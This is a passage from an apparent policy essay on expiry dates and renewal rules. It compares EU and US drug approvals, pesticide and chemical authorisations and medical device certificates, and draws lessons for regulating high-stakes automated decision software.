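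Another weakness is that the exception covers safety but not doubts about whether a medicine works, which can last for years. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* (2023) summarises research on 48 cancer medicines that the EU approved for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, the benefit was still uncertain for about half of those uses. Of 44 uses that started without survival data, later studies showed a survival gain for three.

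That finding is weaker evidence against the reform than it first appears. Many of these medicines must have come up for their five-year renewal around the time the researchers checked, and the approaching date had evidently not made companies settle the question. The reform also lets regulators set deadlines for further studies of a medicine's effects. These requirements address the problem more directly than a general renewal does, but a company that misses a deadline keeps its authorisation until a regulator acts.

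### Yearly renewal while evidence is owed

Europe's strictest renewal schedule applies to conditional authorisations, which last one year. EUPATI, a training programme for patients, notes that the ordinary five-year rules do not apply to these medicines. The Commission can grant a conditional authorisation when patients have an unmet medical need and the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of missing data. The company must be likely to supply the data, and the package leaflet must mention that they are still due. Each authorisation carries specific obligations, usually to finish a trial. When the company has met them, the Commission can replace the conditional authorisation with an ordinary one.

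On paper this is the strongest form of periodic reauthorization in drug law, but regulators revoked or suspended none of the medicines given conditional authorisation in its first ten years. EMA's 2017 review of that period counted 30 such medicines, of which 11 had moved to ordinary authorisations. The 2023 article says conditional authorisations should be reversible if the expected benefit does not appear, but barely are. Its example is ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Later trials had not established that ataluren worked, yet it remained on sale at more than €200,000 per patient a year.

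The Commission has since refused to renew the licence for ataluren, which it had authorised in 2014 under the brand name Translarna. In September 2023, after another trial had failed to confirm a benefit, EMA's committee recommended against renewal. The company, PTC Therapeutics, asked for a re-examination, and the committee reached the same conclusion in January 2024. The Commission would normally have refused renewal within months, but in May it sent the opinion back and asked the committee to consider more evidence, including data from a patient registry. The committee recommended against renewal twice more, and the Commission followed that advice in March 2025.

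Translarna stayed on the market for those 18 months because the renewal procedure was unfinished. Its patients had a fatal disease and few other treatments, and some families were convinced that it helped. According to PTC, the Commission pointed to provisions of EU law that individual countries could use to keep supplying the drug after the refusal, so existing patients would not necessarily lose access. The yearly deadline led to a refusal only after almost a decade of renewals and a long dispute.

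Other cases went faster. In January 2019 a large trial found that olaratumab, a conditionally authorised drug for a rare group of cancers, did not help patients live longer. The manufacturer did not contest this, and the Commission revoked the authorisation that July through a separate review, without waiting for a renewal date. In early 2024 the Commission refused to renew Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, after a trial failed to show that it was better than an existing treatment. A regulator can refuse more easily when the applicant can return with better evidence, as happened with Blenrep, which was authorised again in 2025 after new trials showed that it worked in combination with other drugs.

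These cases suggest that a company's willingness to accept a bad result affects how quickly a medicine is withdrawn at least as much as the renewal date does. The date is more useful when a company resists, because the company has to justify keeping its licence, and the regulator does not have to prove that the medicine is harmful.

The reform includes withdrawal rules that software regulation could copy. A company that takes a medicine off the market must explain how this will affect patients already taking it. Before permanently giving up the authorisation for a critical medicine, the company must offer, on reasonable terms, to transfer that authorisation to someone willing to sell the medicine, or to let them use its data. The reform also creates an emergency authorisation that ends when the Commission declares a public health emergency over. Countries may then, in exceptional circumstances,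 let people already on the medicine continue for a transitional period. An equivalent of the transfer rule for software would require handing over code and records to a successor.

### A one-time re-review in the United States

American drug approvals have no routine end date. From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. It applied this requirement to the thousands of drug products the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938, and gave their manufacturers two years to gather evidence.

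The FDA called its review the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on science, to assess the drugs. Panels of specialists read the medical literature and the manufacturers' submissions, and graded each claim on a label from "effective" to "ineffective", with grades such as "probably effective" in between. The FDA then allowed manufacturers of drugs in the middle grades to supply more evidence, and required those with ineffective drugs to stop selling them or defend them.

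By 1984 the programme covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. About a third of the products it had decided on failed, whereas only about 7 percent of sunset reviews in Texas ended with the outright abolition of an agency or program. The comparison is rough, because the FDA was applying a new test to drugs that had never had to pass it, while many Texas agencies had already survived a sunset review. A first review under a new standard is likely to find more failures than a repeat review.

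Companies and doctors had come to rely on many of these products. One was Panalba, which combined tetracycline, its main ingredient, with a second antibiotic and was a major source of income for its manufacturer, Upjohn. The reviewers concluded that the second antibiotic added risk without benefit. Upjohn took the FDA to court and lost in 1970. Patients did not lose treatment, because doctors could still prescribe tetracycline by itself. Upjohn depended on Panalba far more than patients did. A reviewer of software should likewise separate an agency's or vendor's reliance on a system from the public's.

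It also helped the FDA that manufacturers bore the burden of proof. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* that a manufacturer could not demand a hearing unless it first offered the kind of evidence the law required. Testimonials from doctors who liked a drug were not enough. If the FDA had needed to prove that each of more than a thousand products was useless, the review would probably have taken decades longer.

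The FDA's review was slow. The American Public Health Association sued over the delays, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the FDA to follow a timetable. Even then, some manufacturers kept selling disputed products for decades while their hearing requests were pending. Donnatal, a combination of a sedative and plant extracts for bowel complaints, remained on sale into the 21st century with a label that called it "possibly" effective. Congress had set a new test and put the burden of proof on manufacturers, but it had not required products to leave the market if the FDA failed to finish by a certain date, so they could stay on sale for as long as the review lasted.

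### Accelerated approval without an expiry date

In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases before anyone knew whether they helped patients live longer or feel better. Under this route, called accelerated approval, a company can rely on a substitute measure, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Accelerated approval resembles Europe's conditional authorisation, except that the American approval lasts until the FDA withdraws it.

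Some companies have taken a long time to complete their confirmatory trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. A few trials were more than five years late. Approval itself can slow the trials, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor may be reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

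Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA converted 29 of them (63 percent) to regular approval. Companies or the FDA withdrew ten (22 percent), and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46.

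Conversion to regular approval was therefore more common than proof of the benefits that matter most to patients. The FDA accepts other measures for regular approval, such as the time before a cancer grows. There can be good reasons for this, since survival data take years and patients often switch treatments. But counting conversions as successes overestimates how many drugs proved their value, and judging a renewal rule for software by the number of systems that passed would lead to the same mistake. The study also found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period.

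### The dispute over Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011, mainly on the basis of a trial with 463 women. In that trial, 37 percent of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who received a placebo. The approval relied on later birth as a substitute measure, so the manufacturer still had to show that babies were healthier.

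Results from the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women came out in 2019. About 11.0 percent of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. Serious complications or death affected 5.6 percent of newborns in the Makena group and 5.0 percent in the placebo group. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the larger trial did not confirm the original finding or show a benefit for babies.

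The manufacturer argued that the two trials had studied different women. Fewer than a quarter of the participants in the second trial were in the United States, and the rate of early birth was much lower than in the first, so the second trial might have missed a real benefit for American women at high risk. Some doctors pointed out that no other drug had approval for this purpose. FDA staff replied that they could not find a benefit in any subgroup, including American women. The manufacturer's argument was a good reason to run another trial in high-risk women, but a weaker reason to keep selling the drug, since it left the benefit unproven.

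In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawing Makena. The agency formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer used its right to a hearing, held in October 2022. There the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during another trial. The manufacturer then offered to withdraw it gradually, so that women who had started the injections could finish them. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April 2023, with immediate effect.

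Makena's approval ended four years after the trial results and two and a half years after the formal proposal to withdraw it. Translarna's ended 18 months after the first recommendation against renewal. Two cases are too few to show that expiry is faster, particularly since the American advisers were almost evenly split at first. But Makena's manufacturer could sell the drug throughout the dispute, so it gained from every delay. It would have had much more reason to hurry if the approval had been set to expire a year after the trial unless the company showed a benefit.

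Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and by the date of approval it must set conditions such as enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months instead of once a year, and they break the law if they do not pursue the trial diligently. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a quicker procedure that includes a meeting, a written appeal and public comment. A bill that Representative Frank Pallone had introduced earlier that year would have made approvals expire automatically if companies did not complete their trials in time, but Congress left that provision out.

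### When a date adds something to monitoring

Safety monitoring is good at finding drugs that injure people in unusual ways but much worse at finding drugs that do nothing. Some women who took Makena gave birth early, but some would have done so anyway, and no individual doctor could tell the difference. More than a thousand ineffective products were on sale in America before the FDA's re-review, and most had not caused an obvious disaster. Showing that a drug did not work required comparing people who took it with people who did not, and manufacturers with a product on sale had little reason to pay for that comparison unless a regulator made them.

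A fixed renewal date is therefore most useful when an approval depends on evidence that has been promised but not yet produced, or when the approval predates the current approval standard. It adds less for a well-studied medicine with good monitoring, so Europe can reasonably drop the ordinary five-year renewal. The date should also depend on when the evidence will be ready. If a trial takes four years, regulators can use the first three yearly renewals to check whether it is on schedule, but they can't judge the result until the fourth.

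Most high-stakes automated decision systems look more like conditionally authorised medicines than ordinary medicines. Australia's aged-care algorithm, for example, already sets funding levels, although studies of how well it works are still missing. Software also lacks much of the monitoring that Europe relies on for medicines. A patient can report a rash, and regulators can compare that report with thousands of others, but a person who gets funding level 3 may have no way of knowing that a better tool would have assigned level 4. Europe's decision to abolish routine renewals for medicines is therefore a poor argument against expiry dates for software, at least until operators have comparable monitoring.

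The analogy with drugs fails when a system changes often. A medicine's active molecule stays the same, and a company needs permission for important changes to how it makes or labels the product, so evidence about it accumulates. The second Makena trial, for example, tested the same hormone that doctors were prescribing when the results came out. If a vendor updates its software every month, a four-year study may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A single renewal followed by indefinite permission, which was reasonable for a molecule, would make little sense for such a system.

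Frequent change also makes it harder to say what a reviewer is renewing. One solution is to require the vendor to run every new version on the same set of past cases and report how many decisions change. If a new version changes 2 decisions in 10,000, the old evidence probably still applies, though the reviewer should look at who those two people are. If it changes 800, the vendor should have to produce new evidence. This test is far easier for software than for medicines, because a new drug can't be tried on past cases. However, it shows only whether the decisions changed, so a reviewer would still need to follow real people to learn whether the decisions were good.

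## Pesticides and industrial chemicals: renewal with the burden on the applicant

European law also sets end dates for chemicals, and companies must produce most of the evidence for keeping them. A pesticide ingredient stays on the market only if a company applies again, with up-to-date studies, before its approval ends. The law is stricter for some hazardous industrial chemicals, banning their use from a set date unless a company obtains an exception. Dependence was a problem from the start because farmers and manufacturers had relied on many of these substances for decades before anyone reviewed them.

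### How a pesticide approval runs out

The EU approves pesticides in two steps. The Commission approves the active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed, insect or fungus, and national authorities then authorise each product that contains it. If the Commission refuses to renew a substance's approval, every product that contains it has to leave the market.

A first approval lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15, according to *Plant protection products* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on three cases. The limit is seven years for substances that the law classes as "candidates for substitution", meaning that they are more hazardous than most and farmers should replace them where they can. A company has to apply for renewal about three years before the approval ends and supply new studies wherever the science or the legal requirements have changed.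 One member state drafts an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) organises a review by experts from other countries, and the Commission proposes a decision on which national governments vote.

An approval ends if nobody applies to renew it. If a company applies on time but the review is late for reasons beyond the company's control, the Commission extends the approval until the review is finished. Most of the problems have come from this extension rule.

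### The first review of old pesticides

In 1993 the Commission began reviewing every active substance already on sale in at least one member state, about 1,000 in all. Lawmakers had expected the review to finish by 2003, but it took until March 2009. EUbusiness reports the Commission's results.

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 26% | 250 |
| Failed on safety | 7% | 70 |
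| Dossier missing, incomplete or withdrawn | 67% | 670 |

Two-thirds of the substances therefore disappeared because no company defended them to the end of the review. Only about 320 were judged on the evidence, and a little over a fifth of those failed, compared with about a third in the American re-review of old drugs. *Impact of European legislation on marketed pesticides* (Karabelas, Plakas and colleagues, 2009) gives a slightly different count, with 704 of 889 substances withdrawn, but shows the same overall pattern.

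The totals don't show how many of the undefended substances were dangerous. Some companies must have expected to fail the review. Others had old, off-patent products that earned less than a full set of safety studies would have cost. The studies cost much the same whether a substance protects wheat or parsnips, and Pest Magazine's *Pesticide review programme completed under Directive 91/414/EEC* reports that the industry worried about losses in niche markets. For software, a rule that puts the burden on the applicant would likewise clear out old tools that nobody maintains, but it could also remove a good tool whose vendor is too small to pay for the evaluation.

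As in the American drug review, regulators could remove substances on this scale because companies bore the burden of proof. They could remove about 670 substances that no company defended, without having to prove anything about them.

The EU sometimes gave farmers more time when they depended on a substance that failed review. It refused to approve the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater contamination, but let a few countries keep certain "essential uses" until 2007. This was narrower than a general extension, because each country had to name the crops for which it had no good substitute.

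### Late reviews and repeated extensions

Regulators have struggled to keep up with the renewals that followed. PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* says that many reviews run up to ten years late. PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides, but the official record also shows long delays. The Commission had extended the approval of the fungicide boscalid five times by 2022, and that of another fungicide, dimoxystrobin, six times by 2021. It refused to renew dimoxystrobin in 2023. PAN Europe calls that ten years too late, though the delay is about seven years if counted from the end of the first approval in 2016.

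Those seven years are the drawback of a generous hold-over. Farmers could keep using dimoxystrobin, and its manufacturer, like Makena's, could keep selling it, throughout the review that eventually led the Commission to conclude it should not stay on the market.

Three environmental groups asked the Commission to reconsider its extensions of the approvals for boscalid, dimoxystrobin and glyphosate, and went to the EU's General Court when it refused. In November 2025 the court ruled for all three groups. It held that an extension is temporary and exceptional, so the Commission may not grant one automatically or systematically. The Commission must estimate how much longer each review will take and extend the approval by that time, "neither more nor less", instead of granting repeated short extensions. It must also check whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for example by sending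 inadequate data, even if the authorities were partly to blame.

The check on the applicant is probably the most useful part of the ruling. A company that can keep selling during a late review gains from submitting a poor dossier, unless it can lose the extension for doing so. The requirement to set one realistic extension may have less effect, since regulators could replace three one-year extensions with a single three-year one. But a regulator that has to justify three years at once attracts more attention than one that asks for another year.

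The court annulled the Commission's refusals to reconsider the extensions, but its judgments did not take any pesticide off the market. By then, dimoxystrobin was already gone and glyphosate had a new approval. PAN Europe says the Commission has kept proposing extensions since the ruling.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller, and its approval has come up for renewal twice.

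| Decision | Approval then ran until |
|---|---|
| First approval, 2002 | June 2012 |
| Extension, 2010 | December 2015 |
| Extension, 2015 | June 2016 |
| Extension, 2016 | December 2017 |
| Renewal for five years, 2017 | December 2022 |
| Extension, 2022 | December 2023 |
| Renewal for ten years, 2023 | December 2033 |

Of the 21 and a half years from July 2002 to December 2023, glyphosate spent about six and a half on extensions.

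Some of the delay came from a scientific dispute. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, but in November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency relied on published research, including studies of commercial mixtures, while EFSA also used companies' unpublished studies of glyphosate itself. The Commission first proposed a 15-year renewal, but too few governments supported it. It settled for five years in 2017, after more than a million Europeans had signed a petition for a ban.

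The second review ran late too. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency announced in May 2022 that they needed another year, partly because a public consultation had drawn a record number of comments. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern but listed several data gaps. Governments then voted twice without reaching the required majority for or against renewal. EU procedure then left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years.

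The deadlock resembles the tied vote in the invented county in the first section, except that here someone had the power to break the tie. An expiry date gives opponents much less power if one body can renew without winning a vote. The reviews still produced some changes. The 2023 renewal bars farmers from spraying glyphosate on a crop to dry it out before harvest and sets maximum doses.

It is hard to say how much farmers' dependence affected these decisions. The legal test for an ordinary pesticide is safety, and EFSA's findings gave the Commission a reason to renew regardless of what farmers wanted. Dependence had a clearer effect in France, where President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2017 to end glyphosate use within three years. The government later abandoned that deadline because many farmers had no workable substitute.

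### The proposal to end fixed terms

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to give most active substances an approval with no end date. The proposal is part of Omnibus X, a package that amends ten food and feed laws. Fixed terms would remain for candidates for substitution and for substances whose risk assessment shows uncertainties or data gaps (Dupré and Kpenou, *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation*, 2025). The Commission would reassess other substances when it saw scientific reasons to do so. According to PAN Europe's *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (2026), 49 synthetic substances, including glyphosate, would lose their end dates.

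The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives two main reasons for ending routine renewals. The renewals take up significant resources without matching gains in safety, and authorities frequently miss the legal deadlines.

The missed deadlines alone are a poor reason, because more staff could also fix them. In September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked the European Parliament to pause the package pending an independent assessment of its effects. According to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), their letter cites EFSA's statement that a modest increase in its resources could significantly speed up work on the backlog.

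The argument about safety gains is more serious, and the evidence is mixed. The Commission can already review an approval at any time, and in 2013 it restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after new research on bees, without needing an expiry date to do so. The case of chlorpyrifos, another insecticide, better supports routine renewal. For years American researchers had published evidence that it harmed children's development, yet European farmers went on using it. In 2018, while its renewal was pending, Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean re-examined a manufacturer's rat study and reported effects on the brain that the study's conclusions had left out. EFSA then found that it could not set any safe level of exposure, and the Commission refused renewal in January 2020. Farmers had to stop using chlorpyrifos about three months later.

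Regulators refused to renew chlorpyrifos even though it was widely used. The company had to prove safety, so unresolved doubts about genetic damage counted against it. But making applicants supply the evidence also lets them choose the laboratory and write the first account of the results. Outside researchers found the problem in this case only because they could get the underlying data. A renewal rule for software should give outside researchers similar access, or a vendor's summary of its own tests may go unchallenged.

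On 30 September 2026, national governments took a position between the current law and the proposal. The figures come from *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (The Brussels Times, 2026) and *Landwirtschaft*, a German press agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

| Matter | Current law | Commission's proposal | Governments' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk substances | Up to 15 years at first | No end date | No end date |
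| Most other substances | 10 years, then up to 15 | No end date | 15 years, then up to 25, with exceptions |
| Selling and using up products after approval ends | Up to 1.5 years | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |

Longer terms would reduce the workload. An agency responsible for 400 substances must finish about 27 renewals a year if each lasts 15 years, but only 16 if each lasts 25. But a mistake can also last longer. If the Commission renewed glyphosate for 25 years in 2033, the next routine review would not be due until 2058. The governments want officials to check regularly for new science between reviews, which could help, although the approval would still continue by default.

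The longer period for using up old stock applies after a refusal. Germany's national science academy, the Leopoldina, objects that it prolongs exposure to substances whose risks regulators have already judged unacceptable. Farmers need time to change their methods, but a three-year period would double the existing maximum.

None of this is law yet. The Parliament has postponed its vote to 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026), and negotiations with the governments can't begin until it has a position. The two members leading the Parliament's work want to loosen the rules further than the Commission does, according to *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026), a newsletter critical of the package. Fifty-two medical and scientific organisations have called for an independent assessment. About a thousand people protested in Strasbourg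 on the day the delay became public (Mao, 2026, *«Avec Omnibus X, le futur sera encore pire !»*).

### Industrial chemicals that need permission

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, is stricter about some of the most hazardous industrial substances, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the environment. When the Commission puts a substance on the authorisation list, it sets a "sunset date" after which nobody may use the substance without permission, apart from a few exempt uses.

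Companies must apply by a deadline at least 18 months before the sunset date. An applicant can succeed by showing that it adequately controls the risk, but this isn't possible for many substances because no safe level of exposure is known. In those cases, the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) give opinions, anyone may submit information about alternatives, and the Commission decides after a vote by national governments.

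Permission covers particular uses and carries a review date, commonly after 4, 7 or 12 years. To keep using the substance after that date, the holder must submit a new report, with an updated search for alternatives, at least 18 months beforehand. A holder that files on time can continue until the Commission decides, as can a first-time applicant that meets its deadline.

The law also provides for a substitution plan, a timetable of the steps a company will take to switch to an alternative. The plan matters most when a suitable alternative exists in general but the applicant can't yet use it, perhaps because it has to rebuild a production line. The Commission can then grant permission if the company submits a credible plan.

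In 2016, the Commission authorised two lead-based pigments used in yellow and red paints. Sweden challenged the decision under the alternatives rule, arguing that safer pigments were already available. The General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2021. The General Court said the applicant must prove that no alternatives are available, so the Commission must refuse authorisation if real uncertainty remains after it has examined the evidence.

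The Commission has granted permission for hundreds of uses and refused only a handful. As with the old pesticides, though, the count of refusals leaves out companies that never applied. Nobody applied to keep using musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance ingredient, so its use ended at the sunset date. Applications are expensive and their outcome is uncertain, so a company with a tolerable substitute has good reason to switch.

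### The chromium trioxide case

Manufacturers use chromium trioxide to put a hard, corrosion-resistant coating on metal products, from aircraft parts to machinery. It causes lung cancer in exposed workers. Its sunset date was 21 September 2017. A group of suppliers applied for authorization on behalf of many customers, and the Commission did not decide until December 2020. The customers could lawfully keep using the substance during those three years because the suppliers had applied on time.

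The Commission granted most of the uses until September 2024. The European Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the permission for several major uses. The Commission had acknowledged significant gaps in the evidence on workers' exposure. The application also covered such a wide range of products that it could not show whether each one lacked an alternative. The Commission had tried to solve this by limiting permission to coatings that needed certain properties, such as hardness, which left each company to judge whether it qualified. The court held that such conditions could not make up for missing evidence.

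This is a useful limit on conditional renewal. A reviewer can reasonably require a company to improve its ventilation, but can't approve a use before establishing that the case for it holds. An agency that sought one permission for "risk scoring" across police, courts and benefits would create the same difficulty, because a good alternative might exist for one use but not another.

Even so, the ruling had little immediate effect on users. The court kept the permission in force for up to a year to avoid a sudden gap, so it could last until as late as April 2024, five months before its review date. Many companies also filed their own applications, adding to the regulators' workload. In April 2025 ECHA proposed replacing individual permissions for chromium trioxide and related substances with a general restriction, which would ban some uses and allow others below set exposure limits. Companies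 would then no longer have to apply for each use and justify it again at a review date.

### Does the alternatives test reward dependence?

When renewal depends on whether alternatives exist, a company that has spent nothing on finding a substitute can truthfully say that it has none, and its neglect helps its case. ECHA's criteria can make this worse. An applicant may get a 12-year review period if it shows that research has failed and no alternative is likely for a long time, while a company close to a solution may get only four years. It makes sense for regulators to look again when an alternative might be ready, but the longer period also gives companies a reason to sound pessimistic about finding one.

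Supporters reply that the test gives firms a reason to develop substitutes. If a rival can show that its safer product works, the established company may lose its permission and the rival may gain its customers. The lead pigment case partly supports this argument, because the availability of substitutes undermined the authorisation. A short permission can have a similar effect. In January 2016 the Commission allowed 13 companies to keep using HBCDD, a flame retardant in polystyrene insulation, but only until August 2017, because a replacement was already reaching the market. The companies had stopped by then, but the review date was not the only pressure on them, since an international treaty had listed HBCDD for elimination in 2013.

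On balance, the reply is convincing where several firms compete and a rival can sell its product to the same customers. The objection is stronger where a substitute takes ten years to qualify, as some aircraft coatings do, or where only the applicant has the data needed to build one. Many public agencies have the second problem with their software, because the vendor holds the code and the agency has no other supplier. Requiring a substitution plan for the first permission, an idea some software proposals borrow, would at least make someone start looking for an alternative before the first renewal.

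## Certificates that expire: European medical devices and high-risk AI

A public authority decides whether permissions for drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals continue, but for riskier medical devices in the EU, a private company usually decides and issues a certificate with an expiry date. The EU's AI Act copies this arrangement for a small share of high-risk AI systems. The device precedent is discouraging because lawmakers postponed the end dates when thousands of certificates were about to expire at once.

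### How a device certificate works

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to check whether products meet EU safety law. For a medical device, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which reviews the evidence on the device, audits the manufacturer and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE marking on the device and sell it across the EU. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, such as sticking plasters, mostly check their own products, but a pacemaker needs a certificate from a notified body.

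Under the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, a certificate lasts at most five years. The manufacturer has to renew it each time, whereas most medicines needed only one renewal. If a certificate expires, the manufacturer must stop supplying new devices, but hospitals can keep using the ones they already have.

A notified body that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a German notified body had certified its quality system. Partly in response, the new regulation tightened oversight of notified bodies and required stronger clinical evidence.

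### Why so many certificates came due at once

The stricter rules also applied to devices already on sale. Manufacturers needed new certificates by 26 May 2024, when the last certificates issued under the old rules would expire. The notified bodies also had to qualify again, so few were available at the start. Before the postponement, the European Commission counted 36 notified bodies for medical devices and 26 more applications.

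The queue grew much faster than the notified bodies could clear it. The figures for October 2022 come from a Commission survey summarised in Casus Consulting's *EU Commission 2023 Notified Body Survey MDR IVDR*. The other figures, which cover 35 notified bodies, come from a press release on Publicnow (2024).

| Date | Applications | New certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 |
| October 2022 | about 8,000 | about 2,000 |
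| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 |

In October 2022, about 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. To replace them all in the remaining 19 months, notified bodies would have had to issue about 1,100 certificates a month, but they had averaged about 120 a month since the regulation took effect. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because manufacturers would have dropped some obsolete products anyway. Still, notified bodies could not have replaced even a much smaller number in time, and Team-NB (2023), their own association, says this was already evident by the end of 2021.

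By March 2023 about 21,400 old certificates were still valid, and about 17,100 of them were due to expire in 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). It is much harder to say how many devices patients would have lost, because one certificate can cover many devices and an old device that disappears may have a newer equivalent. According to an industry paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register, more than half of manufacturers had stopped supplying some devices or planned to. In that figure, a company that drops one slow-selling product counts the same as one that drops its whole range. The paper also reports that certification costs had more than doubled, even for unchanged products.

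Manufacturers caused some of the delay themselves. By October 2022 they had applied for only about a third as many certificates as were due to expire. The same problem affected diagnostic tests, which have a separate regulation. The share of tests that needed a notified body rose from about 8 percent under the old rules to about 80 percent under the new ones. By June 2023 manufacturers had filed only 1,150 applications, and most applications were incomplete, according to *MDCG raises alarm over lack of MDR, IVDR applications*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In the pesticide cases, the EU's General Court required the Commission to check whether an applicant had contributed to a delay before extending an approval. With thousands of device makers in the queue, there would not have been time to check each one.

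### The 2023 postponement

On 20 March 2023, the EU published a law postponing the deadlines. It cited an imminent risk of shortages and of a public health crisis, according to a notice from ANMDMR (2023), Romania's regulator of medicines and devices. The law's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, attributes the problem to both a lack of capacity at notified bodies and a lack of preparation by manufacturers, especially smaller ones. The deadline is now 31 December 2027 for the highest-risk devices and 31 December 2028 for most others.

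To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024, sign an agreement with a notified body by that September, and make no significant changes to the device's design or purpose. The application deadline was useful because it excluded companies that had no intention of producing new evidence. The ban on significant changes was riskier because, although it stopped manufacturers from selling an altered device under an old certificate, it also gave them a reason to put off improvements.

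In October 2024 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, told the European Parliament that the extensions had helped avoid shortages (Euronews, 2024). That is likely, given the numbers, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the extensions. The approaching deadline also had some effect, as manufacturers filed about 3,500 more applications between October 2022 and March 2023, before the postponement became law.

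Lawmakers extended the deadline without having to decide whether any particular device deserved to stay on the market. If they hadn't, hospitals would have lost supplies of good devices along with bad ones, only because a notified body had not yet read the file. A single end date for a whole sector makes the threat of refusal much less credible than separate dates spread over several years. It also creates the next peak in work for notified bodies, because certificates they issued in 2023 reach their five-year limit in 2028, when the last of the old devices are also due.

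### The proposal to drop the five-year limit

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the time limit on certificates. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would instead require notified bodies to review each device periodically while its certificate remains valid, at intervals that depend on the device's risk. According to the UK Government's *EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, notified bodies could still set an end date where they had justified grounds.

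The Commission argues that unpredictable and costly certification leads manufacturers, particularly small ones, to withdraw devices or launch them late. It describes the repeated postponements as a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place. Its evaluation found that the stricter rules were making devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. It estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. That total covers many other changes, so it is a poor measure of the cost of renewals alone.

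European lawmakers ended routine renewals for medicines, arguing that continuous monitoring could do the same job. That argument is weaker for devices because the proposal also reduces monitoring. Notified bodies now audit each manufacturer every year, but could wait two years between audits if its record is good, according to a cost estimate the European Commission published with the proposal. Manufacturers would update their safety reports less often. They would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents, but not those involving a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a threat to public health.

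BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wants to keep the first five-year term. Its *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026) proposes that a certificate become unlimited after one successful reassessment, unless the notified body has reasons to set another end date. This is close to the rule Europe is abandoning for medicines, but it suits devices better because a new implant may reach the market with little long-term evidence and its faults may take years to appear. BEUC also objects that the text is unclear about how often periodic reviews must happen and what they involve.

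*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, raises the same question about frequency and notes that industry associations had made ending five-year recertification a key demand in 2023. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, welcomed the reform by 191 votes to none. In its opinion, which the Council of the EU circulated, it asked for clear and uniform review rules to replace the fixed term. Without such rules, notified bodies that review manufacturers less often could draw clients away from those that review them more often.

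The evidence for the change is also disputed. In October 2024 the Socialist group (S&D) in the European Parliament opposed centre-right calls to abolish recertification without a proper assessment, according to its *Medical device safety is non-negotiable*. The Commission then made its proposal without a formal impact assessment, which it considered unnecessary and too slow. It relied instead on its evaluation, stakeholder surveys and the cost estimate. Those sources can show what renewals cost, but deciding whether to end renewals also requires knowing how many faults they uncover that audits and incident reports miss.

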